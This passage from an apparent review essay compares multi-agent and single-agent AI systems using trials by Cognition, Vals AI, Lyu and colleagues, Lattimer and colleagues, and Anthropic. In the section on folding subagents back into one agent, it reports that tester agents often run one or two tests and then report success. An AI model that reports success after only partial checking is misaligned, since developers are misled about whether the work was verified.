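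Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, objected to agents that split a job, work on the parts at the same time and merge the results at the end. His example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands its task and builds a moving background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The final agent then has to combine these two mistaken parts.

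Yan argued that copying the original request into each subagent's prompt doesn't solve this. In a real product, the user and the agent have usually exchanged several messages, and the agent has made tool calls, before it splits the job. Any of those details can change what a part of the job means. His first principle is therefore that agents should share their full histories instead of single messages. Even then, two subagents working in parallel can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background may end up in different visual styles. With every action, an agent makes small choices that nobody specified, and two agents may choose differently. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

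The simplest design that follows both principles is one agent with one continuous history. For jobs too long for the context window, Yan suggested using a separate model to compress the history into the main details, events and decisions, though he admitted that this is hard to get right. He also considered letting agents talk through their differences as engineers do, but thought the models of 2025 couldn't do this reliably enough.

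Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan approved of Claude Code's subagents as they were in June 2025. They mostly answered questions, wrote no code, and never worked at the same time as the main agent. The benefit was that their investigations stayed out of the main agent's history. Searches can run in parallel because one search doesn't change anything another relies on, but two agents writing the same program can make changes that invalidate each other's assumptions.

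Yan gave an invented example and no measurements. Mieczkowski and colleagues later recorded real conflicts of this kind, including one between the agents that planned to round the same numbers differently.

### What Cognition changed its mind about

Ten months later Cognition was running multi-agent systems itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still objected to agents that write in parallel, but reported that teams can work well when one agent does all the writing and the others advise.

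The first of Cognition's designs pairs a coder with a reviewer. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each code change that Devin writes, about 58% of them severe. The design works best when the reviewer has seen none of the coder's history, which appears to contradict Yan's first principle. He explains that after hours of work the coder's context has filled up with text that makes its decisions worse. A reviewer that starts from the code alone also has to work out what the code does, and may question an instruction that the user got wrong. The reviewer doesn't write code, so it can't make decisions that conflict with the coder's, and the coder uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to choose which findings to act on. Yan gives no figure for false alarms or for a coder that reviews its own work, so his figures are evidence that the reviewer finds real bugs, but they don't measure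 how many of those bugs need a second agent to find.

In another design, a small, fast model can consult a larger one when it gets stuck. This mostly failed with Cognition's SWE-1.5 as the small model, because it often judged poorly when to ask and what to ask about. It worked better when both models were strong. Cognition has run Claude and GPT together in its products, with the main agent sending each subtask to whichever model handles that kind of work best, and Yan reports gains on the hardest problems. Kim and colleagues, however, found that weak orchestrators with strong workers beat strong orchestrators with weak workers, so a weak lead model may do better when it doesn't have to judge its own limits.

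Cognition also lets a manager agent split a large job among child agents. The managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't read, and wrote them as if the child agents had the same context. Child agents didn't pass discoveries on to one another unless specifically prompted to. Yan thinks models haven't been trained in settings that require this. He calls arbitrary networks of agents negotiating with each other "mostly a distraction".

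### Building web applications

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the evaluation company Vals AI, directly tests the subagents in current products. In October, Vals AI had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each build 50 web applications from written specifications, alone and as teams, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Each team's lead could run up to five subagents at once and received the same short instruction to split the work, delegate it, then integrate and check the result. Other agents then tested each application by clicking through it in a browser, and the score is the share of tests passed. Each setup ran once per application.

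| Model and effort | Single agent: score | Cost per app | Minutes | Team: score | Cost per app | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 |

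Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and would remain so after correcting for four tests. The other three differences could be due to chance, but the trial doesn't rule out useful gains. For example, the interval for Opus at maximum effort runs from −1.4 to +8.3 points.

The team at medium effort cost two and a half times as much as the single agent, so a fair comparison would be with a single agent that also cost $3.07. Vals AI didn't run one, but Sol's two single-agent results, at $1.22 and $4.82, allow a rough estimate. If the score rises linearly with cost between those results, a single agent costing $3.07 would score about 83.5%, 1.4 points below the team. If each doubling of cost adds the same number of points, it would score about 85.3%, slightly above the team. The trial's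 one significant gain is therefore about as large as a single agent might have achieved by spending the same money on more reasoning effort.

But the team finished in 12 minutes, while the single agent at maximum effort took 38. Changing the model mattered at least as much as adding subagents. One Opus agent at medium effort cost less than Sol's single agent at maximum effort and scored higher than any Sol setup, though it beat the best of them by only about a point.

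Most of the extra cost comes from text that the agents read repeatedly. Every subagent has the specification and its own working notes in its context, and the program resends all of it with each model call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 17 million for the lead and 55 million for the single agent.

As lead, Sol usually divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually wrote a shared contract for how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. A contract settles in advance some of the implicit decisions that worried Yan. The waves explain why Opus's teams took longer than its single agents, up to 2.3 times as long. Neither approach is clearly better for quality, since Opus had little room to improve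 on 91.5%.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Lyu and colleagues compared one Codex agent with Codex's own subagents on longer tasks and tried to find out why subagents helped. In the ProgramBench benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and can run the original to compare outputs. In NL2Repo, it has to write a Python library from a specification alone. The agent never sees the tests that decide its score. The researchers drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ten at each difficulty level, and used three generations of OpenAI's Sol models.

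Subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as a single agent. At equal cost, the single agent scored at least as high. On ProgramBench, nearly all the gain came from the hard tasks.

Teams scored higher partly because single agents stopped too early. On atlas, a hard task that involves rebuilding a tool for managing database structures, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests before stopping, while a team passed 77%. When Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to run the original program's commands and record their outputs before writing any code, it passed 75% for a fraction of the team's cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone on the same task, and subagents added only two percentage points. Newer single agents work longer and check more before they stop, so subagents help less.

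The researchers also tested single agents and teams that could not stop early. On three hard tasks, the program told the agents to keep improving their work until the budget ran out, up to 20 hours of agent time. These runs cost about $500 each on average for a GPT-5.6 Sol team, compared with less than $20 for a run that ends when the agent chooses. The teams overtook the single agents late in these runs, at equal cost, except where the team's code broke. This is one of the few matched comparisons from 2026 that favor teams, but it covers only three tasks, chosen because single agents did badly on them.

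Part of the advantage came from starting with an empty history. As its conversation grew, a single agent kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. When Lyu and colleagues handed the code to a series of single-agent sessions that each began with an empty conversation, progress was faster at first on all three tasks. A developer can restart an agent this way without building a team.

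The rest of the advantage seems to depend on how the agents divided up the code. On a tool for displaying differences between files, the single agent put nearly all of its code in one file, and the team finished clearly ahead. Where the single agent divided its code into modules, the gap was small or the single agent won. But the long-run team was told to give each subagent its own module, while the single agent had to choose its own approach. Telling the single agent to write in modules would show whether this part of the advantage requires a team.

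A smaller replication with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code showed similar patterns.

### Mathematics and team structure

The prover that Lattimer and colleagues published in December 2026 provides the strongest evidence from the year's trials that organizing agents helps. On 23 hard problems, its phased organization solved more than twice as many as independent agents did, and a team of four solved a number in between.

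Their ideas came from research on how people manage organizations. They compare agents getting stuck on one idea to human groupthink. Agents can also learn false lessons from their own past results, which management researchers call superstitious learning.

The results don't include token counts, so they don't show whether the budgets were equal. A fair baseline would give the independent agents as many tokens as the phased system used and have one more call choose among their answers. With only 23 problems, chance could explain why the team of four solved about five more than the independent agents. Chance is much less likely to explain why the phased system solved about ten more.

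In another experiment, on a benchmark called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, but which structure was better depended on the task. This is good evidence that structure matters when a developer uses ten agents, but the experiment didn't test whether a single agent with the same total budget would do as well.

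### Groups of up to 80 agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published tests of much larger groups that had no lead agent. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own computer and the same prompt, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. Anthropic compared the group with its existing method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

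| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | About 310,000 |
| Coordinated group | 266 | 27 million | About 100,000 |

The group used a third as many tokens per flaw as the independent agents, but about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look. Counting only flaws in those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The group's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to choose where to search, which Anthropic could also have given to independent agents. Nobody tested independent agents with that freedom, and they might have found the same flaws as each other, which a forum helps to prevent.

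Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws. Those 12 are less than 5% of the group's 266 but more than half of the independent agents' 21, so running the independent agents as well would have added nine flaws. The group also found new flaws at a roughly constant rate, and its agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. How much a group finds depends heavily on the model, since Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws with the same arrangement.

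Anthropic's second test was harder to divide than a search for flaws, in which an agent that misses one does no damage to the others' work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, and players couldn't make sense of the controls. Assigning roles such as artistic director and play tester, or appointing one agent as chief executive, made little difference. This is a poor result for MetaGPT's central idea, though Anthropic didn't have a single agent build the game for comparison.

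Coordination did change with the model. In groups of 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and worked on shared files.

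Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built either programs that simulate light rays or compilers that compile themselves. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Adding agents to get a wider range of ideas may therefore produce many versions of one idea, as Cui and colleagues also found with creative tasks.

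The last of these tests used hidden profiles, in which the facts that everyone shares favor the wrong choice. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Over 400 rounds per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, because most agents stayed with the choice that the shared facts supported. One agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The gap for the best model is much smaller than the one Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured with small models, but splitting the facts among agents still lowers accuracy by about 15 points compared with putting them in one context.

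### Folding subagents back into one agent

The companies' practical advice has moved toward fewer agents. Anthropic's undated guide *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Some customers spent months building elaborate teams, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. In one experiment, agents assigned to plan, implement, test and review used more tokens on coordinating than on the work itself.

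The guide recommends dividing work by the information it needs. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the context behind the code. A subagent is useful when a side task brings in a lot of text that the main task doesn't need. For example, a customer-service agent that looks up an order might add more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to its context, but a subagent can read the history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. Testing also works well as a separate job, because a tester can run a finished program without the context in which it was built. Testers often run one or two tests and report success, so the guide advises telling them to run the full set.

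Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) goes further and advises many business customers to remove the agents that sort requests, plan the steps or cover one subject area, and to give that work to the main agent. The main agent instead uses "skills", sets of instructions that it loads only when a task calls for them, and finds its tools by searching. In comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills frequently produced better work than a team of subagents or one agent with a single huge prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company ran a customer service on about a dozen specialist subagents, which made it slow and inconsistent in tone.

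Anthropic blames much of this on how large companies work, with each department building its own subagent until the system resembles the organization chart. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade report on the article, lists other problems Anthropic described. Details are lost at each handover, departments write contradictory rules, and they measure their own parts but not the whole system. One customer reported that its system ran about twice as fast after moving to a single agent.

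Anthropic still uses a team of agents for its own research system, and it still recommends subagents when a long context measurably lowers quality, when separate tasks can run in parallel and their contexts aren't needed afterward, or when one agent can't choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

The advice is plausible because it agrees with independent tests, such as Xu and colleagues' single-conversation workflows, but the evidence behind it is thin. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and "frequently" leaves unclear how many companies did better with a team. Companies that asked for help with a badly designed team are also more likely to gain from removing it than companies whose teams worked well. Some of the gain may come from giving the new single agent a cleaner prompt than the old team had.

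Commercial interest affects these reports in different directions. Anthropic sells tokens, so it earns more from a system that uses 15 times as many as a chat, and it also sells the research system it praised in 2025. Its October advice to use fewer agents goes against that interest and is therefore somewhat more credible, though cheaper and faster agents may also attract more customers. Cognition argued for single agents when it sold one and for managed teams once it had built them, which could reflect bias or lessons from its own product. Neither company published the tasks, transcripts or raw scores that outsiders would need to judge whether its claims were biased.

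Vals AI reported scores, costs and intervals for all eight setups, including those where teams gained nothing. But its task suits a team better than most repairs to existing software do, because a web application splits naturally into a database, an interface and a few other parts.
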